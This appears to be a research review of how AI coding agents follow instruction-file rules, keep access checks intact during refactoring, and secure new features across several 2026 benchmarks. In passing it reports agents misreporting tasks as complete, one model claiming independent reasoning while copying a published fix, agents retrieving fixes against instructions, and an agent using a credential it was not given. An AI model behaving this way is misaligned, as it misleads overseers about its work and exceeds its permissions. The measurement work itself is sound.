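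Many safety rules are of the easier kind, which an agent can follow and still complete the request. An agent told "Never remove an ownership check" can still clean up the billing code. "Only the security team may change the permissions module" is harder to follow when the request requires such a change, because the agent then has to stop and find a person. The benchmark suggests that agents will often make the change themselves, so a team with a rule like this would be unwise to rely on the instruction file alone.

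### Precise rules and vague ones

Making a rule precise isn't enough to ensure that agents follow it. Voria and colleagues tested only explicit instructions with a visible result, and agents never followed more than a third of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often left out McMillan's comment, even though that requirement was very precise.

A precise rule is useful mainly because something outside the model can detect when it is broken. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4 percent of unaided runs and in 8 percent when AGENTS.md contained the rule. When a message told it that it had not run them, it did so in all 27 runs. That message came from a benchmark that already contained the right answer, so a real project would need its own reliable way to detect violations.

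Agents also interpret vague rules differently from one another. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives a clear example. Dhuri preregistered hypotheses and analysis code, then tested a 278-word rules file on four agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents extended small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. They did each task with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Hidden tests, which the agents could not see, measured whether the result did what the task described.

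The experiment was mainly meant to test whether the rules file prevented bugs, but it could not answer that. Automated checkers flagged 31 possible errors, such as unsafe database queries. Dhuri read each one without knowing whether the agent had the rules file, and all 31 were false alarms. The agents wrote no real bugs of the kinds the checkers covered, with or without the file, so the file had none to prevent. This again suggests that current agents avoid many standard mistakes on small tasks by default.

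With the rules file, Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent to 67.7 percent, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Two of the file's rules conflicted. One required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Under the other, any endpoint whose requests might be retried had to require an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The second rule included payment calls as an example but did not define its exact scope.

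Codex required the key on endpoints whose tasks had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so many of them failed. The other three agents interpreted the rule narrowly, and the tests reflected Dhuri's own narrow interpretation. Codex's broader interpretation is defensible, because a third rule told agents to choose the strictest reading when something was unclear. With the neutral file, Codex passed every test.

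In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete although more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests passed because they were based on its interpretation of the rule. Codex broke the software by following a written rule closely, as happened with the stale files that Xu and Wu tested.

The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary projects. The main file of each application had only 57 to 123 lines, and the median application had eight hidden tests, so one misreading could cause half of them to fail. Each combination of agent, application and file ran once. The entire loss came from six of the twelve applications that Codex worked on, and the 11 mistaken reports came from four, because later steps inherited the first error. Dhuri had also turned off the harness's prompts asking a person to approve risky actions.

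### When a refusal comes from outside the model

Dhuri also tested situations where an agent might take a dangerous shortcut. In one, the approved endpoint refused the agent's request, but the documentation described an older route, marked "do not use", that would have worked. Three of the agents were tested on this in 45 runs, and they stopped and reported the refusal in 44. In another situation, the agent's credential did not work, but a more powerful one was in a file the task did not require, and the documentation described a destructive administrative command. The agents asked a person for confirmation in 28 of 45 runs.

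This looks very different from the benchmark of contribution rules, where no agent handed over work unaided. A likely reason is that a server had blocked the agents here, so they could not continue by the normal route, whereas the only barrier in the contribution benchmark was a sentence in a file. No experiment has compared the two directly.

The rules file may have changed one behaviour. It added a rule that the agent must never use a credential it had not received for the task. Without the file, OpenCode used the powerful credential successfully in all five runs. With the file, it did so in none of the five, although in one run it tried and a filter blocked the request.

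The filter, which Dhuri calls a gate, was a program between the agent and the service that rejected a fixed list of requests. It was meant to be off in half of the runs with the rules file and half of the runs without it. A scripting error left it on in every run where the agent interacted with the service, so the experiment can't show what the file would have achieved alone. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every attempt.

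A gate works the same way however a model interprets its instructions, but someone has to list the forbidden requests in advance. It also checks only requests, so it would not detect an edit that deletes the owner comparison from `show_invoice`. Catching that edit requires checking the code itself. ContextCov does this by turning the rules in instruction files into automatic checks.

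## What happens to existing protections when agents refactor or clean up code

Refactoring is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so a correct refactoring preserves every invariant. If a page rejected requests from unauthorized users before the edit, it still rejects them afterwards. The agent can preserve a guard without knowing the rule behind it, because the old code shows what behaviour to keep.

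### How an edit loses a guard

The agent that cleaned up the invoice page lost the owner comparison while moving shared code into a helper. A guard can also disappear when the agent fails to pass on a parameter. Suppose a clinic's booking site uses one function for both staff and patients:

```python
def find_appointments(clinic, patient=None):
    rows = db.appointments(clinic)
    if patient is not None:                    # the guard
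        rows = [r for r in rows if r.patient_id == patient.id]
    return rows
```

Staff pages call it without a patient and get the whole list. The patient page passes in the logged-in patient and gets only that person's appointments. Both pages then sort the results by time, so an agent moves the sorting into a shared function:

```python
def sorted_appointments(clinic):
    return sorted(find_appointments(clinic), key=lambda r: r.time)
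```

The guard is still in the code, but the new function never passes it a patient, so patients now see everyone's appointments. The program runs without an error.

An agent may also delete a check because it looks redundant. An infusion pump's touchscreen code might check that a dose is within the limit, and the code that drives the motor might check it again. The second check looks like duplication, but doses sent over the hospital network may never pass through the touchscreen code.

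Finally, the agent can miss a call site, which is a place where other code calls a function. Suppose the agent moves an ownership check out of `delete_document` and into its callers, but updates only four of the five. Users can then delete other people's documents through the fifth.

A search of research preprints found no experiment that directly tests, at scale, how often agents break existing protections when they refactor code. Such a test would put a working authorization check in a program, ask an agent to refactor the surrounding code, and then send an unauthorized request to the result. The closest work is *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which describes models removing validation or bypassing permission checks over many rounds of edits, without triggering scanners that look for known flaw patterns.

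*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written code that passed its checks but was insecure. In 41 of the confirmed failures (24.1 percent), the agent introduced a vulnerability that was absent from the code it received. This figure does not measure how often agents remove existing protections, because it is a share of failures rather than of all edits, and some of the vulnerabilities were in newly generated files such as build scripts.

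Other studies measure whether certain statements remain in a file, whether callers still work, or whether tests still pass. These measurements can show how often models damage existing code, but guards are a small part of that code and ordinary tests often don't check them.

### Rewriting a single file

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) had three models refactor 450 Java files from 15 open-source systems to remove code smells, which are signs of poor structure such as an overlong method. The models followed a fixed workflow of planning, editing and checking, and saw one file at a time, without its tests or the rest of the project. Automated checks then compared each file before and after the edit without running the code.

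| What the check looked for | GPT-5.5 (% of files passing) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exception handling | 95.8 | 92.4 | 96.2 |
| Code that a framework relies on | 94.4 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Signatures of public methods | 93.3 | 86.2 | 94.2 |
| Conditional statements | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Critical assertions and failure calls | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

The last row probably doesn't measure what the models did, so it is weak evidence that they deleted assertions, which are a kind of guard. Each model passed on exactly 257 of 450 files, even though their edits differed widely. Among the outputs with fewer code smells, for example, Gemini had removed 562 methods and GPT-5.5 had removed 142. An identical count is more likely if the result depends on the original files or the workflow than if each model deleted assertions independently.

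Other results add to the doubt. On 150 of the files, Waseem and colleagues also prompted the same models directly, without the workflow. All of those outputs passed the assertion check, compared with 58.0 percent of the workflow's, although direct prompting changed far more code (a median of 65 lines against 14). Between 82 and 90 percent of the workflow's outputs passed the study's "complete" preservation measure, which can't include the assertion check because only 57.1 percent passed that check. The paper gives no formula for the assertion check, so it's unclear how it scores a file that had no assertions. Without an explanation, the 57.1 percent figure is not evidence that models strip assertions from four files in ten.

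The row on conditional statements is more informative, since an ownership check is usually an `if` statement. Between 10 and 14 percent of outputs failed on conditional statements. Some of those changes were probably harmless, because good refactoring often simplifies conditions.

Running the code gives better evidence. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 short Java programs more readable, five times in a row. Of these programs, 154 had usable tests. Across the original and rewritten versions, 1,070 of 59,489 test runs failed (1.8 percent). Some tests failed even on the original code because of the test set-up. Each round of refactoring lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and did not count superficial ones, such as a reworded error message.

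The refactored programs typically still did their main job but failed on an edge case, such as empty input. Guards often exist to handle unusual cases, so they may be more at risk than an average line of code. However, Peitek and colleagues did not count guards separately, and their programs were mostly common algorithms, with no users or permissions to protect.

GPT-5.1 also consistently removed comments when the prompt did not mention them. In the infusion pump's code, a comment such as "network doses bypass the touchscreen" might be all that stops the next agent from deleting the second check.

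### Changes that affect other files

A refactored file can look correct and still break code elsewhere. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested five model configurations on refactoring the same 150 Java files, all of which other parts of their projects depended on. The prompts described each file's dependencies. Of 1,455 complete results, 106 (7.3 percent) detectably broke at least one caller, and 290 (19.9 percent) failed an automated indicator of whether behaviour had stayed the same.

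The study's screening rules rated 93.8 percent of the 1,455 results high-risk, which greatly overstates the damage. Only 65 results had conclusive tests, and 60 of those passed, including 50 that the rules had rated high-risk. With so few conclusive tests, Waseem and colleagues could not establish how many of the 1,455 results changed behaviour.

A broken caller is often the safer kind of failure because someone notices it. In Java, for example, a call with the wrong arguments usually stops the program from compiling. The clinic's missing patient and the fifth caller of `delete_document` cause no such error.

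*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could explore and edit whole repositories. Professional engineers wrote 70 refactoring tasks, such as merging duplicated logic or moving code into a new module. To pass, an agent had to keep the existing tests passing, pass new hidden tests and leave the test files unchanged. A language model also graded the change against a checklist that included whether the agent had removed old definitions.

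In results from May 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.57 percent of attempts, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 passed 44.29 percent. Scores had risen with every Claude Opus release over the previous eight months, so current models would probably do better.

Without the checklist, 60 to 80 percent of attempts passed the hidden tests. The 20 to 40 percent failure rate is an upper limit on how often the agents damaged existing behaviour, because the tests also covered the new interface that some tasks requested.

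In one task from k6, a load-testing tool, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method that reuses earlier results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the method, but the method repeated the work on every call and failed a hidden test in all three attempts. The model also left the old procedure in place, although the request said to remove it. The leftover code was only clutter in k6, but if a team were moving an access check into a new function, an old unchecked function left behind would let other code bypass the check, and tests of the new function would still pass.

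Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the files each agent edited with those in a reference solution. Even the best model missed call sites in a meaningful share of tasks, and success rates generally fell as the required change grew. Missing a call site is one of the mistakes that can lose a guard, and this is the clearest evidence that agents make it, but the study does not report whether any of the missed call sites involved security.

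### Deleting code that looks obsolete

In a clean-up, the agent has to decide which code the program no longer needs. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RepoClean* with 200 tasks from 34 popular Python projects. They took code that developers had deleted in the past, put it back into the current version, and kept the cases where this made tests fail. The agent had to find and delete the old code without breaking the rest. On average, the correct solution deleted 257 lines across 16 files.

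The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got every test file to pass in 23.0 percent of tasks, compared with 21.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 17.5 percent for GLM-5.3. All the models used the same minimal harness with a 60-minute limit. Many of the other models' runs ended at the limit, but GPT-6 Astra submitted its work in all 154 of its unsuccessful runs.

These low scores mostly reflect how hard it is to find all the obsolete code. How often agents broke something that worked is more relevant to guards. In 113 of the tasks, at least one test file passed before the agent started. The seven models made 791 runs on these tasks, and in 115 of those runs (about 15 percent), a test file that had passed before the run failed afterward. In 72 of the 115 runs, the agent also fixed at least one failing test file, so progress on a task did not rule out damage elsewhere.

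In a task from the explainshell project, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone, and the test passed. One of the benchmark's tests failed because it called the missing method. An agent that mistook an ownership check for leftover code could likewise delete it and write a test that passes because the check is gone.

Agents delete much less when nobody asks for a clean-up. When Yuan and colleagues gave three models 40 of the tasks with a general request to repair the software, the share of obsolete code that the agents removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. Agents are therefore probably more likely to delete a guard that looks obsolete when asked to clean up code than when asked to fix a bug.

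### Edits that nobody requested

Agents sometimes restructure code while doing another task. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files.

Such extremes are unusual. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 agent-written patches for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. Of these, 21.43 percent contained refactoring that the request had not called for, compared with 36.72 percent of human developers' patches for the same issues. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for current models.

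Agents' patches had 58 percent lower odds of compiling if they contained unrequested refactoring, after adjusting for factors such as task difficulty and patch size. In one example, an agent working on the library jackson-databind added a parameter to an existing method when it should have written a second version. Other code required the original method, so the program no longer compiled.

Unrequested refactoring was not significantly associated with whether a patch resolved the issue. This is only mildly reassuring about guards, because passing tests was the only criterion for counting an issue as resolved.

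*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured unrequested edits more broadly. It tested ten combinations of harness and model on tasks from 115 repositories, using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tasks the agent wrote the code for a missing function, and in others it managed files, for example by moving an existing function to a different file. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten combinations, with Claude Code's rate in brackets.

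| Problem in the code | Writing a function (% of tasks) | Managing files (% of tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid syntax | 0–58.5 (0) | 0–20.0 (0) |
| Unintended change to surrounding code or imports | 0.2–21.5 (0.2) | 3.5–17.5 (8.5) |
| Changed function signature | 0–3.3 (0) | 0–4.5 (0) |
| Unintended change to the function's content | 2.2–59.3 (2.2) | 3.5–38.0 (30.0) |

When the agent was writing a function, the measure compared only the docstring, the text that describes what the function does. The 59.3 percent in the last row therefore does not mean that agents rewrote working code in most tasks, and the figures for function-writing tasks do not measure changes to guards.

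The file-management figures are more relevant because they are based on comparing the whole function. An agent that moves a function should normally leave its content unchanged, but Claude Code's rate of changed content was 30.0 percent, and the highest rate was 38.0 percent. The measure does not distinguish a deleted check from a reworded docstring, so the share of these changes that affected behaviour is unknown.

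Do and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses. Across all types of task, the rate of unintended changes to a function's content was 11.9 percent in smolagents and 16.9 percent in OpenHands. When they added written rules, such as an instruction to inspect the surrounding code first, the rate fell only slightly in smolagents, to 11.7 percent, and rose to 18.6 percent in OpenHands.

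The researchers then combined rules with specialised tools chosen for each task, including one that can change only a single function. The rate dropped to 0.3 percent in smolagents and 10.7 percent in OpenHands, where agents could still use the ordinary editor and shell. Limiting what an edit can change seems to work better than asking the agent to be careful, as long as the agent has no other way to make changes. This limit protects guards elsewhere in the program, but not those inside the function the agent is editing.

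### Comparing the new version with the old one

An agent's own tests are unreliable for catching a missing guard. SWE Atlas also includes 90 tasks in which agents write tests. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the agents' tests on both the working code and a version with the tested function disabled. The agents usually tested what the code should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

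In one task, GPT-5.4 used already-read messages to test a function that processes incoming email. The working function does nothing with such messages, so it returned the same result as a disabled version, and the test passed on both.

Software can also compare the old and new versions automatically. Liang and colleagues describe differential fuzzing, which sends many generated inputs to both versions and reports any difference in the results. It has exposed changes that existing test suites missed, although finding no difference does not prove that the versions are equivalent.

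*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends that agents submit this kind of evidence with every refactoring. An agent would list the callers the change affects, the tests and comparisons it ran, and what those checks did not cover.

To test access rules, the generated inputs have to include requests from different users, because a fuzzer that stays logged in as one user would never send a request as another.

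## Whether agents add needed protections when they build features

A new feature has no old version to compare it with, so a tester has to know in advance what the feature should refuse. The history of open-source projects provides some of this knowledge, because developers have often released a feature, learned that it was vulnerable, and added a fix and a test for the flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to build SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents reimplement the same features. "Vibe coding" means letting a model write software with little supervision.

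### How SusVibes turns an old vulnerability into a task

Zhao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities, about 3,000 of them in Python, and kept only those that also changed the project's tests. In the version just before each of these commits, the feature worked but was vulnerable, and the commit removed the flaw.

To make a task, an agent deletes the whole feature from the vulnerable version. A second agent writes a request for the feature in the style of a GitHub issue, without hints about how to implement it. A third agent compares the request with the fixed version line by line. If the fixed code contains anything the request does not call for, the process repeats with a larger deletion.

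The functional tests are those the project had before the fix, and the security tests are those the fix added. Zhao and colleagues accepted a task only if the tests gave the right results on three versions of the code:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

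The benchmark has 200 tasks from 108 projects and covers 77 of the weakness types in MITRE's catalogue. The average project has 162,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution has 172 lines. A task has about 69 functional tests but only about four security tests. The agent receives the request, the repository and a general reminder to pay attention to security, but not the security tests.

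In one task, the agent has to add a repository-cloning method to GitPython, a library that runs Git commands from Python. To pass the security tests, the solution needs a one-line check for unsafe options before it runs Git.

Other flaws are harder to see. In a task from the web framework Django, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function to compare a password with the stored one. The function returned immediately if the password was missing or unusable. It passed all the functional tests, but the response in those cases was measurably faster than for a username that did not exist, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames were real.

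SusVibes contains only features that human developers originally implemented with a security flaw. Each task is built so that the original code would pass every functional test and fail the security tests. The scores therefore measure how agents do on features where developers have already made a security mistake, and agents could leave a much smaller share of ordinary features vulnerable. Each task's security tests target one historical flaw, though, so a solution that passes may still contain others.

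### What the pass rates count

The functional pass rate and the secure pass rate both use all tasks as the denominator:

```
functional pass rate = working solutions / all tasks
secure pass rate     = solutions that work and pass the security tests / all tasks

secure share of working solutions = secure pass rate / functional pass rate
```

Zhao and colleagues count a solution as secure only if it also works, because an agent that wrote nothing would introduce no vulnerabilities. The security company Endor Labs uses the same rule for its public leaderboard, which is based on SusVibes (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

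In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 in the research harness SWE-agent had the highest functional pass rate, 61.0 percent, and a secure pass rate of 10.5 percent. It produced 122 working solutions, of which 21 (about 17 percent) were secure. On the leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 had a functional pass rate of 87.2 percent and a secure pass rate of 37.4 percent, so about 43 percent of its working solutions were secure.

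The secure share helps someone judge whether a change that passes its functional tests is safe. It is less useful for ranking agents, because each agent solves a different set of tasks. In the OpenHands harness, 40 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working solutions were secure, compared with 25 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's, but Gemini solved fewer than half as many tasks and may have solved the easier ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the 29 tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini still led, with secure solutions to 8 tasks (27.6 percent) compared with Claude's 5 (17.2 percent), a difference of three tasks.

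### Results from the first paper to November 2026

The first paper tested nine combinations of model and harness, and none had a secure pass rate above 12.5 percent. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code raised the functional pass rate from 15.0 to 34.5 percent, but the secure pass rate stayed at 4.5 percent.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later presented *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* at the machine-learning conference ICML with a revised set of 186 tasks from 100 repositories. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 57 percent of these tasks and solutions that were also secure for 11.8 percent, so about 21 percent of its working solutions were secure. The secure rate was slightly higher than on the 200-task version, but the model was the same, so the rise does not reflect progress by agents.

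Most newer results come from Endor Labs' leaderboard, the Agent Security League, which uses the 200-task version. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) listed 21 combinations of agent and model in June, each of which attempts every task once. The prompt tells the agent to follow good security practice but does not reveal the vulnerability. Endor Labs excludes some tasks with overly strict tests from the percentages, and the scores are consistent with 179 remaining tasks, so they are not directly comparable with those in either version of the paper. For example, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.3 and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard.

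| Date (2026) | Model and harness | Functional (%) | Secure (%) | Working solutions that are secure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3 | 6.1 | 13 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9 | 11.2 | 13 |
| April | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Cursor | 72.6 | 29 | 40 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
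| September | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8 | 36.9 | 57 |

The best agents have become considerably better at writing the needed protection, and not just because more of their code works. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all produced working code in 85 to 87 percent of tasks, but their secure pass rates were 11.2, 24.0 and 37.4 percent. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still contained the historical flaw.

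OpenAI's models also improved. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Codex CLI's secure rate rose from 20.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

The newest entry is in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.2's secure pass rate is level with Fable 5.1's, and it finished a typical task in 1.9 minutes, down from 7.2. The 57 percent in the table does not show another advance, because Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions after judging that the model had remembered the original fix. The removals make the functional pass rate lower than the share of tasks in which the code worked, and the 57 percent describes a smaller and different group of tasks.

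The harness also affects the score. Claude Fable 5 scored 29 percent on security in Cursor (Compagna, *Claude Fable 5, take two*, 2026), but 19.0 percent in Claude Code a week earlier (Compagna, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos Grade Hype*, 2026). That gap is larger than many gaps between models. Small differences mean little because scores are uncertain by 2 to 3 percentage points, which Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* estimates from ten repeated runs of 20 tasks.

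Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents write unsafe code. But the League's scores have risen quickly, and a company exaggerating the problem would have little reason to publish that improvement. The academic work has a smaller commercial tie, because HydroX AI, which employs one of the paper's authors, paid for part of it.

### Fixes that agents copied or remembered

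SusVibes uses public projects, so the correct fix for every task has already been published. An agent that finds or remembers the fix can pass the security tests without working out what protection the feature needs.

Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) reports that some agents reconstructed fixes from Git history despite instructions not to. Compagna's *Recall, not reasoning* (June 2026) reports an audit that confirmed 182 cases of agents recovering an existing fix. In 137 cases, the model had remembered the fix from its training data. Only six involved a fixed copy left in the workspace, and nearly all the rest involved Git history or the web.

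In a task from Mako, a library for generating web pages, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of Mako in a workspace folder used for testing and printed the finished function. The agent wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but the record of its work contained no earlier draft or idea for the function. It then copied the function character for character.

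Remembered fixes are harder to detect, because two programmers can write the same short fix independently. Endor Labs looks for details unlikely to match by chance, such as long comments copied word for word, repeated typing errors, or the catalogue number of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned. In a task from the content-management system Plone, the agent's code included the original developers' comments about which file types a browser may display.

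Compagna gives scores for three models in Claude Code with and without the remembered fixes:

| Model | Functional (%), with → without | Secure (%), with → without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9 → 87.2 | 41.3 → 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2 → 73.7 | 46.4 → 32.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 77.1 → 60.3 | 31.8 → 19.6 |

Opus 5 is the most secure of the three if remembered fixes count, but Fable 5.1 is if they are excluded. For someone maintaining Plone, a remembered fix protects users as well as an original one. A private billing application has no published fix to remember, so the lower figures, which exclude remembered fixes, are a better guide to how agents would perform there. Those figures may be slightly too low, because Endor Labs counts a remembered solution as a failure even if the model could have found the fix without remembering it. A language model also makes the final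 decision on suspicious cases and could be wrong in either direction.

Scoring errors also distorted the results. Until June 2026, the League decided whether a solution was secure by counting failed tests, without checking which ones had failed. In a task from the image library Pillow, the scoring allowed three failures for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. The League counted one agent's solution as secure after it failed two tests, although one of them was the task's only security test. In other tasks, the scoring marked secure solutions as insecure. After Endor Labs corrected the scoring and removed recovered fixes, the share of secure solutions fell from 23.5 to 14.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

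A few security tests also reject safe solutions because they require implementation details that an agent would be very unlikely to choose without having seen the original fix. Endor Labs excludes these tasks from the percentages but still runs them, because an agent that passes one has probably seen the fix.

### Whether hints and extra steps help

An agent might leave out a guard because it hasn't identified what to protect against. Zhao and colleagues tested this with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4 on the 200 tasks. In one version, the agent first chose the relevant weakness types from a list of all those in the benchmark. In another, the prompt named the exact type that the task's security tests covered.

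| Security guidance | Functional (%) | Secure (%) | Working solutions that are secure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 61.0 | 10.5 | 17 |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses first | 52.5 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Prompt names the weakness | 56.0 | 10.5 | 19 |

Even telling the agent the specific weakness did not improve results overall. It helped the agent secure some features it had left vulnerable, but the agent also broke features that had worked, including some that had been secure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and neglected the rest of the request. In one task from the website builder Wagtail, the agent succeeded with the general reminder but failed when it had more security guidance and spent fewer steps on the feature.

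Agents were also poor at predicting the type of weakness. They chose an average of 7.5 types per task, but their lists omitted the right one for about a quarter of the secure solutions and about two-fifths of those that worked but were insecure.

Newer models seem to benefit more from extra security work, at least when it is a separate step. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks, using SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code.

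The models' code worked in 83 to 95 percent of tasks but was also secure in only 24 to 36 percent of tasks. A sentence asking for good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

Kabanov had more success by requiring a written account of how someone might attack the feature, called a threat model, before coding began. This raised the secure pass rate to between 43 and 49 percent, and adding a security review of the finished code raised it to between 47 and 56 percent. The whole procedure used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone.

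In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model described the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. The models could also often name the defence when asked directly. Missing knowledge therefore explains only some of the omissions. The benefit of the final review is consistent with this, since a reviewer can compare the finished code with the plan.

Kabanov's ordinary scores are higher than the same four models' scores in the League, which range from 14.5 to 24.0 percent secure. Endor Labs removes remembered fixes, which may account for part of the gap, but differences in harness or prompt could also explain it. The gains from threat modelling and review are probably more reliable than the absolute scores because they come from comparing the same models with and without those steps.

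### Smaller tests and misleading averages

Research on this question began with single files. In 2022, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, by Pearce and colleagues, examined GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. Zhao and colleagues note that about 40 percent of the programs Copilot generated in that study were vulnerable. That result predates agents that can read a repository and run tests, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

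Veracode, which sells code scanners, still tests models on small programming tasks. It gives each model 80 of them, in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java, with no security instructions. It checks the code for four kinds of flaw: SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query; weak cryptography; cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text runs as code in a web page; and log injection, in which untrusted input forges or corrupts log entries. The pass rate is the share of tasks without the flaw. Veracode does not require the code to pass functional tests, so its pass rates are not comparable with the secure pass rates from SusVibes.

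Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56 percent in July, compared with 55 percent a year earlier. Veracode concluded that security had stayed flat while the amount of AI-written code had surged. But the average covers eleven models, and GPT-5.5 scored 68 percent while six others scored between 50 and 53 percent. Since a developer uses one model, the average is a poor measure of the security available from the best one.

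An average can hide much of the progress in the best result. In the Agent Security League's June 2026 figures, the mean secure pass rate of the 21 combinations was 13.4 percent, and the best was 24.0 percent. Adding Fable 5.1's score of 37.4 percent would raise the mean by only about one point, but it would raise the best result by more than half.

Veracode (2026) announced on 29 October that its average had reached 62 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73 percent. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 18 models in October but 11 in July. Some of the increase may come from adding stronger models rather than from improvements to existing ones.

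Vonk also found that the average does not match the results for individual flaws:

| Flaw | July 2026 (% passing) | October 2026 (% passing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 12.6 |

The October figures average 50.4 percent, well below the headline figure of 62. The July figures average 49.3 percent, against a headline figure of 56. By these averages, the improvement between July and October is about one point instead of six. Unequal weighting might explain the mismatch, but Veracode did not state any weights in its announcement.

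The best scores do not show a clear trend either. The October 2026 announcement gave 68 percent as the previous record, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The new record is only one point above that, a difference of less than one task out of 80. Veracode's tests thus give little sign of recent progress, while SusVibes shows a large gain among the best agents. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ in many ways, but SusVibes is closer to agents' actual work because it requires them to find their way around a real project.

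The differences between flaws are more informative than the average. A model can avoid SQL injection by using a standard kind of database query, whatever the rest of the program does. But to prevent log injection, it has to work out which data came from a user and follow that data through several functions. Vonk thinks this is why log injection has stayed at around 12 percent in every edition of the test.

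### Which protections are missing

Almost all of these results concern omission failures. SusVibes deletes a version of the feature that never had the protection, and in Veracode's tests, the model writes new code from a short request.

Some of the flaws are not strictly missing guards. In one SusVibes task, the original version of html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, had all the necessary steps but ran them in the wrong order. It removed the dangerous parts before converting unusual characters into ordinary ones. An attacker could therefore write a script tag in full-width characters, which looked harmless during the cleaning and became a working tag afterwards. Fable 5.1 put the steps in the right order, and Compagna reports that no other combination on the leaderboard had solved the task.

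None of the headline figures gives a separate rate for authorization flaws. Zhao and colleagues compared performance by weakness type, but only to see whether different models avoid the same ones. They counted a model as cautious about a type if more than 25 percent of its solutions to the relevant shared tasks were secure. Of the types that met this standard, 58 percent were not common to all three models they compared. None of Veracode's four flaws involves authorization. Nobody can therefore use these scores to estimate how often an agent would omit the ownership check on a new invoice download.

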